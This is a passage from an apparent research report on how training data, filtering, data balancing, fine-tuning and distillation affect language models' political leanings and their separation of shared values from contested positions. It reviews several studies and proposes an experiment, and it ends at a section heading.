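Another method is to have several people judge each item and treat disagreement as a sign that it is contested. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes ETHICS, an early dataset of moral judgements. Paid workers wrote and labelled short scenarios, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones. Maxwell Forbes and colleagues kept ambiguous cases in another early dataset, *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), which contains about 292,000 everyday rules, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Workers estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, and the dataset records their estimates. Recording agreement is more useful than deleting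 disputed items, because later developers can choose their own cut-off or use the disputed items to test a model.

Disagreement among a few raters is an unreliable guide to disagreement in a society. Suppose that 60 percent of people think a particular abortion permissible and 40 percent think it wrong. Three raters chosen at random will still agree 28 percent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), making the case look uncontested. With nine raters, the figure falls to about 1 percent. But if 80 percent of the rater pool thinks the abortion permissible, three raters will agree 52 percent of the time. Keeping only unanimous cases also discards good data. When 95 percent of people agree about a case, three raters will disagree 14 percent of the time.

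Estimates of agreement avoid this problem but depend on what people believe about one another. Psychologists have found that people exaggerate how much liberals and conservatives differ, so a worker might mark a shared value as disputed because she misjudges what her political opponents believe.

A developer can also compare the answers of political groups. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, started with opinion questions from Pew surveys and kept those to which two groups most often gave different answers. This left 200 questions that divided Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divided people by education and 104 by religion. What counts as contested therefore depends on which groups are compared, and a developer who compares only parties may miss a question that divides people by religion.

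Comparing the most common answers also hides how many people in each group disagree, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The table compares their criterion with a stricter test, which requires at least 80 percent support in each party, using three poll results from earlier in this report and two invented ones.

| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Do the parties' majority answers differ? | At least 80 percent support in both? |
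|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with mental illnesses should not be able to buy guns | 89% | 88% | No | Yes |
| Gun laws should be stricter | 89% | 16% | Yes | No |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 84% | 36% | Yes | No |
| Invented statement A | 95% | 55% | No | No |
| Invented statement B | 55% | 55% | No | No |

Comparing majority answers would treat both statements as uncontested, even though statement A divides the parties by 40 points and statement B divides each party almost evenly. When a question has more than two answers, the criterion can also treat it as contested when the parties broadly agree. If one party's most common answer is "very harmful" and the other's is "somewhat harmful", the answers differ even though both parties think it does harm.

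The stricter test is better for finding shared values because it checks whether people in every group agree, instead of whether the groups differ. It still needs a threshold, a list of groups, and survey questions that match the training text. Surveys cover very few of the sentences in a training corpus, so in practice a developer would use them to check a sample of the text that other methods flag.

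### How much political text the data contain

Researchers can study the political content of training data in detail only when the data are public. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined data for OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families that have little training text in common. They drew random samples from five datasets, excluding collections of code and mathematics, and used all of a sixth, smaller one. This gave them roughly 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

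On average, 5.4 percent of documents in the four pre-training datasets leaned left or right, compared with 2.46 percent in the two post-training datasets. Across all six datasets, there were on average about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, but the imbalance was larger in the post-training data. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 in the pre-training datasets, and 4.5 and 6.3 in the two post-training datasets.

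The classifier probably missed more documents on the left than on the right. When Ceron and colleagues tested it on news articles that people had labelled, it recognised 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. Most of its errors were calling left-leaning text neutral, so the true imbalance may be larger. People find such labelling difficult too. Two annotators who judged 200 training documents agreed closely about whether a text supported environmental protection (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less about government finance (0.48).

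The two sides also write about different subjects. Many documents on both sides concern the federal government, climate protection or China. But right-leaning text more often covers subjects such as gun laws, law enforcement, Christianity and legal issues around abortion, while left-leaning text more often covers minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing. Filtering out documents about abortion and guns could therefore increase an existing imbalance towards left-leaning text. If a corpus had 200 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning documents, and the filter removed 10 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning ones, the ratio of left to right would rise from 2 to about 2.7.

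To find out whether models take similar positions to their training data, Ceron and colleagues compared the two on eight broad policy areas, such as social welfare, migration, and law and order. They scored each dataset as

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it. If 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the score is 0.5. They scored the models by asking for their views on 239 statements from European voting guides, with different wordings and 2,160 answers for each statement. The average correlation between a model's scores and those of its training data was 0.88, although the result for Pythia was weaker and not statistically significant.

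That correlation is strong, but it is not good evidence that a model learns its positions from the specific documents it trains on. Each correlation covers only eight policy areas, and the pre-training datasets are so alike (their scores had an average correlation of 0.96) that a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that the result does not establish causation. Testing for causation requires changing the training data and seeing whether the model's positions change.

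### Removing political content

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training a reward model to prefer true statements would also give it a political lean. They used four datasets of true and false statements. Three came from earlier research and covered scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, and questions that tend to lead people or models into common errors. The researchers used language models to generate the fourth, a set of 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods.

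To keep the models from simply learning politics from these statements, the researchers searched the data for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. They also had a language model look for political content in 1,000 examples from each dataset. About 2 percent of one dataset was political, and less than 1 percent of each of the others, including 35 examples about climate change and 10 about politicians. The researchers removed all the political content they found, trained reward models of three sizes on each dataset, and had them score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

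In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The larger models usually leaned further left. So removing explicit political content did not eliminate the reward models' political leanings. The experiment doesn't show how much the filtering helped, because it didn't include a comparison with models trained on the unfiltered data. The difference might have been tiny, since there was so little political content to remove.

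Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause, but style is one of several candidates. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "no" and "not", a model could learn to give both lower scores. To check this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the generated facts but not on the other three datasets, so style may explain part of the result but probably not most of it.

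Another possible explanation for the lean is that left-leaning statements are more often true, at least on subjects with a scientific consensus. If that were the main reason, the lean would probably be especially strong on climate change, but that topic added almost nothing to the baseline lean of the reward models trained on facts. The topic of labour unions added much more. The models preferred right-leaning statements on the death penalty and taxes, and kept their baseline left lean on gun control. Accuracy could still play some role, because disputes over unions are partly about facts, such as how unions affect wages.

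The most plausible explanation is pre-training. The reward models started as Pythia models, which were pre-trained on a large corpus called the Pile. Ceron and colleagues sampled the Pile and found about 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. If careful, factual writing and left-leaning writing often come from the same universities and newspapers, a model that learns to reward one may also reward the other. This would also explain why the larger models leaned further left, since they learn more from pre-training. A researcher could test this by training reward models on the same facts, starting from a base model whose corpus leaned right.

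The test itself may also be at fault. GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs of political statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones sound more natural or reasonable.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

A more drastic filter removes everything written after a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text published before 1931. They wanted to study, among other things, how well it could predict later events, but its training text also predates modern arguments about abortion and assault rifles.

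In June 2026, The Economist gave 25 models, including Talkie, a questionnaire from the World Values Survey, which researchers use to compare values in more than 100 countries. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), the models were often more secular and more supportive of civil rights than the average person in any country surveyed. Talkie was the only exception, giving more conservative and less secular answers. It was still less traditionalist than the countries of Latin America and Africa, though the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul says this of only some of those countries.

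This suggests that the choice of text can change a model's positions considerably. But removing modern politics still left the model with positions, because text from before 1931 has its own politics. That text also reflects views that hardly anyone disputed at the time, such as opposition to interracial marriage.

Talkie's answers are also an imperfect guide to the values in its training text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that some information about the Second World War and the United Nations got into the training data. The developers also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge Talkie's answers during reinforcement learning. Both could have made Talkie's answers more modern than its books. Talkie differs from the other 24 models in much more than the age of its text. For a programming test, Levine and colleagues built pairs of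 models with the same design, one trained on old text and the other on the modern web. Giving the values questionnaire to those pairs would be a fairer comparison.

### Balancing the two sides

A developer who can't remove every source of political lean can try to offset it by including equal amounts of content from each side. Liu and colleagues tested how precise this balance has to be. They reworded each of their survey questions in 25 ways and paired each rewording with the most common answer from one of two groups. They built 11 versions of this training data, raising one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

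They used three base models of seven or eight billion parameters and trained each in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. One stopped there, and the others added one or both of two further methods, in either order:

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a preferred answer more probable and a rejected answer less probable, without using a separate reward model.
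- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model produce several answers to the same question and rewards those that score better than the rest.

The researchers then counted how many of a model's answers matched each group's most common answer. Their agreement score is

n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of matches with the two groups. A model that sides with Democrats on 80 questions and with Republicans on 20 scores 0.8. If 70 percent of its training answers were Democratic, it has amplified the imbalance by 0.1.

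All five ways of training amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. A model that always gives its most probable answer turns a narrow majority into a unanimous one, which might partly explain the amplification. But the researchers still found amplification when they used the probabilities of all the answers, and when they mixed the opinions with ordinary training data. Training that ended with GRPO amplified the imbalance less than training that ended with supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Amplification largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although they still leaned towards whichever group supplied more of the data.

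Training data that mirrors public opinion can make a model more one-sided than the public, because models can amplify imbalances in their data. About 60 percent of Americans want abortion to be legal in all or most cases. If amplification occurs on this question, a model trained on a 60/40 mix of answers will give the majority answer more than 60 percent of the time. An equal mix is safer because it gives the model no imbalance to amplify, and Liu and colleagues found that it produced scores close to 0.5 in most cases.

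A model can score 0.5 and still take firm positions, however. A model that always supports legal abortion and always opposes stricter gun laws scores 0.5 because it sides with Democrats on the first question and Republicans on the second. The score measures balance between groups across many questions, so a developer who wants to avoid contested positions also needs to know how the model divides its answers on each question.

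The mixture also affected the models' answers to questions that the training data did not cover, but less strongly. These answers shifted mainly as one group's share rose from 30 to 70 percent. Balancing the data on guns may therefore affect a model's answers about abortion, but a developer can't assume that it will balance them.

She also has to decide which views to balance. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend giving every opinion an equal share, because that could mean including defences of Nazism. The decision is easier for abortion and gun laws, where each side includes a large part of the public, but somebody still has to choose which texts represent each side. Equal numbers of moderate essays for legal abortion and furious essays against it would be balanced in number but not in tone.

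### When a model acquires its positions

Supervised fine-tuning seems to strongly affect which positions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four base models during post-training by repeatedly asking them 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration. A language model classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

The models' positions changed early in fine-tuning, and the direction depended on the data. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with an older version of ChatGPT, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a dataset of artificial instructions and answers, neutral answers hardly increased, but supportive ones rose by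 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because the older ChatGPT often gave neutral answers or declined to answer. The Llama model may therefore have learned to avoid taking sides, which could hide a political lean instead of removing it.

Later training on people's preferences usually changed the model's positions much less, seemingly because the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset tend to take similar positions. With a dataset built so that the two answers took different positions, preference training could change the model's positions too.

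Still, the later changes were not always trivial. On abortion, three methods of preference training reduced the share of neutral answers by 5, 13 and 10 points. With the third method, support for abortion rose by almost as much as neutral answers fell. A developer who had checked the model only after fine-tuning would have missed this shift.

Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as its later versions. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results above, because OLMo 3's fine-tuning data leaned the same way as its pre-training data, which makes the two influences hard to separate. Base models also answer direct questions erratically, so it is difficult to tell how strongly they leaned before fine-tuning. Pre-training may well supply the default lean, while fine-tuning can strengthen, hide or reverse it.

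### Undoing a lean that already exists

Many developers start with a model that someone else has trained, and its positions may already lean one way. To test whether more training can correct this, Liu and colleagues prepared 11 versions of a Llama model whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each version further on different mixtures of data.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a mixture with between 40 and 60 percent Democratic answers brought the model's score to a balanced 0.5, whatever its original lean. DPO preserved much more of the original lean. A balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and correcting an extreme lean required a clear majority of answers from the other side. Training that included GRPO was even less predictable, and for some starting models no mixture restored balance.

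This may be because GRPO learns from differences between a model's own answers, so if a model gives the same partisan answer every time, there is no better answer to reward. Supervised fine-tuning can supply the missing answer directly. Although it is the method best able to correct a lean, it also amplifies imbalances more than GRPO does, so slightly uneven data can easily introduce a new lean.

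Two models with the same score can also differ in how stable their positions are. Liu and colleagues found that stability depended on the positions a model had held earlier in training and whether later training had changed them. A developer therefore has reason to record a model's training and retest it after any further changes.

### Positions in data that contain no opinions

Filtering by content also assumes that a reader could recognise a political document. Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher", casts doubt on this. Liu and colleagues collected answers from teachers that leaned towards one group or the other, using 5,000 questions from each of three sets: puzzles about what a word refers to, exam questions, and school mathematics problems. They trained students from three model families on those answers.

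In every combination tested, the students of teachers with opposite leanings differed in the same direction as their teachers, even on opinion questions left out of the teachers' own opinion training. Some of the exam questions concern law or ethics, so a teacher's answers to them might reveal something about its politics. It is much harder to see how answers to mathematics problems could do so, and neither a topic filter nor a panel of human raters would mark those answers as contested.

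The researchers gave their teacher models strong leanings, so the effect may be weaker with ordinary models. The effect matters because developers now use language models to write, label and judge much of their training data. Language models also wrote the 4,000 facts in the truthfulness experiment, and if mathematics problems can pass on a leaning, statements of obvious fact might too. A leaning passed on this way could not explain the results for the three datasets from earlier research.

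### What a developer should choose and measure

A developer can start by filtering out contested positions instead of whole topics. She would remove claims that abortion should be legal or illegal, for example, but keep points that people agree on, such as the duty to tell a patient the truth about its risks. Before using the filtered data, she should count how many documents the filter removed from each side. If it removed mostly right-leaning text, she could restore some of it or remove more left-leaning text.

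To balance the example answers about contested questions in fine-tuning, she could use equal numbers of answers that take each side, or answers that each describe both sides without giving a verdict. The second option seems better for her purpose. Equal numbers of one-sided answers can produce a model that sides with each group half the time, while neutral answers at least teach it the conduct she wants. She should include the neutral answers in supervised fine-tuning, where they have the best chance of changing an existing lean, and check that later training doesn't undo their effect.

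Neutral examples may only teach a model to keep quiet about its political leanings, so a developer should not judge the result from open conversation alone. She can also give the model a choice of answers and record the probability of each. If it declines to discuss abortion but gives "legal" a probability of 0.9 when it has to choose, the training has changed what it says more than which way it leans. She should look at each question separately, include questions that the training data did not cover, and reword them to check that the result doesn't depend on the wording. If another language model wrote or graded any of the data, she should test that model in the same way.

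The clearest way to test whether the filter also removed shared values would be to train two copies of a small model, one on the filtered data and one on the same amount of unfiltered data, and ask both about contested questions and cases that nearly everyone agrees on. If the filtered copy shows less political lean on abortion but no longer recognises that lying to a pregnant patient is wrong, the filter has removed part of the shared value. If both copies lean equally, the lean probably comes from somewhere the filter didn't reach, such as the base model's pre-training, and a stricter filter on the same data is unlikely to help.

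## How learning a value or an unrelated subject changes a model's positions

A developer can filter political positions out of training data, but a model might still form them from a value that remains in the data, or from clues about the kind of people who hold that value. Some researchers have studied this by telling a model to hold a value and seeing how its political positions change. Others have trained a model on one subject and tested it on different ones.

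### Telling a model to hold a value

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, took the first approach with 12 language models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave each model a completed moral questionnaire and told it that the answers described its own moral orientation. To make a model endorse care, for example, they marked agreement that compassion is the most crucial virtue and rated cruelty as relevant to right and wrong. To make it reject care, they reversed the answers to all six questions about care.

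The model then responded to the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. The quiz has an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. On each axis, the shift is

Δ = score when endorsing the value − score when rejecting it.

The table gives averages over the 12 models, with the economic score first and the social score second.

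| Value | Rejecting it | Endorsing it | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.96, −0.34 | −4.80, −4.00 | −5.76, −3.67 |
| Fairness | 1.26, −0.40 | −5.27, −4.29 | −6.52, −3.89 |
| Authority | −4.06, −4.50 | −1.16, 2.31 | 2.90, 6.80 |
| Security | −2.87, −4.65 | −1.96, 0.23 | 0.91, 4.89 |
| Self-direction | −2.50, −2.37 | −2.47, −5.05 | 0.02, −2.68 |

Care and fairness moved the models towards the libertarian left, and authority moved them towards the authoritarian right, much as moral foundations theory would predict. Security and self-direction, which come from a different questionnaire, are the values closest to public safety and autonomy. Security moved all 12 models towards authoritarian positions. Self-direction moved them towards libertarian ones on average, with almost no effect on their economic views.

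These shifts are large, but they compare two extremes, neither of which is the model's normal state. Without any moral instruction, most of the models already score on the libertarian left. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that most models give more weight to care and fairness, relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than Americans do. A model told to endorse care scores within a point, on each axis, of the same model told to reject authority. So endorsing care probably changes little, and most of the shift comes from rejecting it. But a model that rejects care treats suffering and cruelty as irrelevant to morality, a view no large political group holds. The result for care is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen if a developer taught a model to value human life.

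The results for authority and security are more worrying because the models told to endorse these values seem to be the ones that moved away from their usual politics. Almost everyone wants to be safe, but if training had the same effect as these instructions, a developer who taught a model to value safety would also make it more authoritarian. However, the researchers tested one value at a time, while most people care about both safety and independence. A model told to endorse both might move much less.

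Some questionnaire items also express positions that the quiz measures. One fairness item is that it's wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing, and fairness produced the largest economic shift of the five values. One authority item is that all children need to learn respect for authority, and the quiz includes a question on whether accepting discipline is the most important thing for children to learn. This overlap can't fully explain the shifts, because when Yuan and colleagues dropped the questionnaire and told the models only that they strongly endorsed or rejected a value, the shift for care grew to −7.26 and −5.47, and the social shift for authority grew to 9.12.

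The quiz includes one statement about abortion, that it should always be illegal when the woman's life is not threatened, and none about guns. Yuan and colleagues publish only the combined scores, so their results don't show whether any value changed the models' answers about abortion. Even if they had published those answers, they would be hard to interpret. A model that accepts the care item against ever killing a human being might oppose abortion because it applies the item to a fetus, or support legal abortion because care also covers the woman.

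Asking a model to predict someone else's politics usually produced bigger shifts than asking for its own. The shifts were even bigger when the model had to choose the policy that would most appeal to a voter with the given values, with a social shift of 9.28 for authority. The researchers suggest that trying to persuade a voter may exaggerate the connection between morals and politics. This is plausible because people exaggerate it too.

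They also recruited 100 people from Britain and the United States, but compared only their views on utilitarianism, which judges actions by overall well-being, and rule-based ethics, not on care or authority. People who leaned towards utilitarianism scored 0.77 higher on the economic axis and 1.86 higher on the social axis than people who didn't. The models shifted in the same directions, by 2.35 and 1.95, so their economic shift was about three times as large. Some of that difference may be due to the method, because the models endorsed or rejected every item while the people only had to favour one side more often than not.

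The quiz has no neutral option, so even a model with no view on a statement must agree or disagree, and a small change in its leaning could look like a reversal. More importantly, an instruction brings out associations between values and politics that the model had already learned. It does not change the model itself, and the next conversation can start without it. A model that learned to value autonomy from thousands of ordinary medical decisions might not connect that value with politics in the same way.

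### Training on one subject and testing on others

In an early study, *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) found that training on a small number of ideologically slanted examples could noticeably change a model's politics, even on topics unrelated to the examples. Those examples were openly political, so a careful developer would probably have caught them.

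Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used examples that a developer might well accept. They wrote 200 questions about economics, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. On what to tax, for instance, the right-leaning answer stressed the economic damage done by taxing capital, the left-leaning answer stressed the concentration of wealth, and the balanced answer weighed efficiency, fairness and administrative cost. The researchers checked by keyword search and by hand that the answers stayed on economics.

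The researchers trained a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set and asked the copies about other subjects. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored every reply from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The table shows how far each trained copy moved from the original model. The averages are calculated from the published results for ten subjects.

| Subject | Right-leaning answers | Left-leaning answers | Balanced answers |
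|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average, academic tone | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Average, chatbot tone | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.02 |

A shift of 0.2 is a fifth of the scale, and it appeared on subjects absent from the training data. Replies to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The result also held without GPT-4.1 judging its own replies. When the models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, the one trained on left-leaning answers chose the left option 84 percent of the time, and the one trained on right-leaning answers chose it 23 percent of the time.

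The training also affected answers about firearms. Graham and colleagues gave the models 1,506 questions from Pew surveys and measured how much closer their answers were to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. Across all the questions, the original model scored +0.05, the left-trained model +0.07 and the right-trained model +0.01. But on a 2020 survey about guns, the left-trained model scored +0.21 and the right-trained model −0.03, the widest gap on any of the 15 surveys. Without a score for the original model on that survey, it is impossible to tell which of the two moved further. There is no separate result for abortion.

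Training on taste in music had an even larger effect on those questions. The researchers wrote two sets of answers to 100 questions about music, one from a progressive fan of pop and hip-hop and the other from a conservative fan of country. The models trained on these answers scored +0.23 and −0.23, respectively, on the 2020 gun survey. The answers contain no argument about gun laws, although the country fan's answers hint at a conservative outlook by recommending Johnny Cash for children and asking for songs without filthy lyrics.

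Some of the training data was close to what a business might use. Training on 62 questions about business and finance had about three quarters of the effect of training on the economics answers. Training on 50 answers about workplace policy moved the model left by 0.15 on average. However, several of the workplace answers take a side on disputed questions such as pronouns and mandatory office work.

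### The balanced answers

In the academic version, the balanced answers moved the model to the right on all ten subjects. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-wing implications compared with the original model. The original may instead have leaned left, with the balanced answers moving it towards the middle. On new economics questions, the model's score went from 0.54 to 0.50, exactly the midpoint.

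The researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma-3, a smaller open model from Google. The right-leaning answers moved its score by −0.04 and the left-leaning ones by +0.09, the same directions as before but with weaker effects. The balanced answers moved it by −0.06, further to the right than the right-leaning answers did. This is partly explained by a move towards the middle, since the score fell from 0.58 to 0.52. But that doesn't explain why, when Gemma-3 had to choose between two options, the balanced training reduced its share of left-leaning choices from 39 to 32 percent, further from an even split.

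Tone may explain part of the shift. When the researchers rewrote the same content in a chatbot's friendly style, the average shift caused by training on balanced answers fell from 0.05 to about 0.02, and the shift caused by right-leaning answers fell by about a third. Since the content and structure stayed the same, some of the political effect must have come from the academic style. A developer who checks only the claims in her data would miss this effect. She should compare a model trained on balanced data with both the original model and models trained on slanted data, and test more than one writing style.

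### Examples in a prompt, and ordinary data in the mix

To test whether the shifts depended on training, Graham and colleagues also put five of the economics examples into a prompt for the original model and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. On new economics questions, this had nearly the same effect as training. On the ten other subjects, training had moved the model by about 0.20 in either direction. Left-leaning examples in the prompt moved it by an average of 0.15, but right-leaning examples moved it by only 0.01, and on criminal justice they moved it to the left.

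The researchers recommend prompting as a quick way to preview what training will do. Prompting would have predicted the effect of training fairly well for the left-leaning answers, but it would have missed nearly all of the effect for the right-leaning ones. The comparison puts prompting at some disadvantage, because the model saw five examples in the prompt and 200 examples four times each in training. Because prompts can be a poor guide to training, the shifts that Yuan and colleagues measured could be larger or smaller than those a developer would get by training a model on the same values.

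Because most developers would not train a model on 200 slanted answers alone, Graham and colleagues added 200 ordinary answers about subjects such as programming and productivity and repeated the training. The average shift caused by left-leaning answers halved to 0.10, though the model still leaned significantly further left on all ten subjects. The shift caused by right-leaning answers fell to 0.02 and remained significant only for the environment and science. The researchers think the right-leaning effect faded more because it had to overcome GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left. Real training data might contain thousands of ordinary examples for each slanted one, which could make the effect too small to notice, but the effect could also build up if many of the ordinary examples shared a slight slant.

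### Favourite sports teams

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. Each copy learned from just under 100 examples, which paired the same question with the name of a team and contained no opinions about anything but sport. He then asked both copies to answer nine questions he had chosen in advance on a scale from 0 to 9, including how much they supported abortion and how much they supported the Second Amendment.

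The Southern and coastal models both moved away from the original model's answers in much the same way, with no clear partisan direction. For example, both gave answers more supportive of the Second Amendment than the original model's, and both gave answers supporting abortion. Terry had instead expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to state opinions. The original model normally responds that it has no personal beliefs, but every training example directly answers a question about a preference. The training may also have made the models less coherent. The original model put at least 95 percent of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the trained models spread theirs more widely. When Terry asked the trained models to explain a score, their answers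 sometimes contradicted it or gave another number as the intended one. He could have tested whether sport and region had anything to do with the result by training a third copy on favourite colours and checking whether it changed in the same way.

The coastal model shows that it would be a mistake to conclude from the Southern model alone that supporting Southern teams makes a model favour gun rights. An experiment on values needs the same kind of comparison, because teaching a model to give verdicts about autonomy also teaches it to give verdicts in general.

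### Guessing who wrote the data

The leading explanation for these shifts is that a model infers what kind of person would have written its training data and adopts that person's other views. Information about the writer helps a model predict text. For example, someone who complains about taxes on capital is more likely than average to favour long prison sentences. A model that has learned such connections can get better at giving right-leaning answers about tax by becoming more like a conservative in general.

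An example shows how weak clues could add up. Suppose a model starts out thinking that the writer is equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican, and each training answer is 2 percent more likely to come from a Republican. After 200 answers, the odds that the writer is a Republican are

1.02²⁰⁰ ≈ 52 to 1.

Based on Pew's 2026 figures for the two parties (84 and 36 percent), the model's estimate of the chance that the writer supports legal abortion would fall from 60 percent to 37 percent after the 200 answers, although none of them mentioned abortion. Training does not literally carry out this calculation, and answers written to the same plan are not independent evidence. But the example shows why checking answers one at a time may fail to reveal a slant. It also implies that five examples should have almost no effect, since 1.02⁵ is about 1.1. That fits the results for the right-leaning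 prompts but not for the left-leaning ones.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Graham and colleagues trained one model on answers written in the voice of a classical music snob. The model moved right on personal relationships and left on the environment, which seems more like imitating a particular type of person than moving along a single political scale. The effect of tone is also consistent with it, since style is a clue to who is writing. Terry describes an earlier experiment in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to behave as if it lived in that century.

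If models do imitate an imagined writer, they may imitate a caricature. The researchers asked the models eight open questions about social groups and issues, such as what they think of immigrants. A judge rated none of the original model's replies as extreme, but 28 percent of the replies from the model trained on academic right-leaning economics. Most free-market economists would not give such replies.

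Other results fit the account of an imagined writer less well. A preference for Southern teams is some evidence of a conservative writer, yet the Southern model did not become more conservative than the coastal one. The team names may have been too weak a clue, since both parties have many fans in the South. Graham and colleagues also asked their models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork. Right-trained models chose right, clockwise and starboard slightly more often, and left-trained models chose them less often. Conservatives have no known preference for turning right, so this looks more like an association between words than an inference about a person. The researchers base their account of the imagined writer mainly on reading the models' replies and leave a proper test to future work. Other researchers have reported neurons that respond to many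 political topics, and these could produce similar shifts without representing a writer.

The explanation implies that shared values are risky mainly when they reveal something about the people who hold them. If Democrats and Republicans are equally likely to say that a patient may refuse a minor operation, the statement gives no clue to the speaker's party. But small differences could add up. Support for the gun restriction that 89 percent of Democrats and 88 percent of Republicans favour is a very slight clue. If 200 training examples all differed by that much in the same direction, the odds that the writer was a Democrat would reach nearly 10 to 1. A developer could prevent this by choosing examples whose differences cancel out, but would still have to check the wording for political clues.

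### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments taught a model a shared value from uncontested cases and then tested it on a contested position. The cooking game study came closest to teaching a value this way, because its programs learned altruism from players' behaviour, but the researchers tested them only on donating money. Yuan and colleagues believe they were the first to measure a model's politics while controlling its moral values, but they used prompts rather than training. Graham and colleagues trained their models, but on disputed economics and on music. No published experiment seems to have done both the teaching and the testing, though one may exist under a different description.

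To run the experiment, a researcher could collect several hundred cases about bodily autonomy that have nothing to do with pregnancy, such as a patient who declines a minor operation, a man who doesn't want to donate a kidney, and a nurse who asks before giving an injection. The self-defence cases might include pushing away an attacker or blocking a punch, but none would involve weapons. Records of what people did would be better than opinions, since the question is about learning from behaviour. People from both parties would judge every case, and the researcher would keep those that nearly everyone in each party accepts and balance any small remaining differences.

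She would then train separate copies of the model on the autonomy cases, the self-defence cases, and a control set with the same format and tone but no moral content, such as whether a recipe needs more salt. The control would show how much of any change comes from learning to give verdicts. She should repeat each run with cases written in at least two styles and with ordinary data mixed in. She would also need a copy trained on openly one-sided answers about abortion and guns, to check that her tests can detect a change in position.

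Every copy would answer questions before and after training, and could say that it is unsure. New uncontested cases would show whether it had learned the value. Other questions would cover abortion, gun laws, compulsory vaccination, and issues that the value doesn't bear on, such as tax. The vaccination questions are useful because a model that applies the value of bodily autonomy should answer them differently from a model that imitates a liberal. Bodily autonomy counts against a mandate, and in the United States conservatives are now more likely than liberals to oppose one.

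| Change after training on autonomy cases, compared with the control | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More support for legal abortion, less for compulsory vaccination, none on tax | The model applies the value to contested cases |
| More liberal answers on abortion, vaccination and tax | The model has inferred a liberal writer |
| Better answers on new autonomy cases and no change elsewhere | The model has learned the value without a position |
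| No change on any question, including new autonomy cases | The training was too weak to test anything |

Learning a value might change a model's position only slightly, and the researcher would need many questions to detect a small change. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, the margin of error for the shift on criminal justice was about ±0.10. To reduce it to ±0.03, she would need about 11 times as many questions, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

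The computing would cost little, since Graham and colleagues trained all 16 of their Gemma-3 versions in about 1.3 hours on a single graphics processor. Most of the cost would be in writing the cases and finding enough people from both parties to judge them.

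## Separating values from positions inside a trained model

Filtering, balancing and retraining all change a model through its data. A developer with access to a model's internal activations could instead try to find and remove those that represent a political position, while keeping those that represent a value. If this worked, she would not have to find every political clue in the training data.

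### Reading and editing a direction

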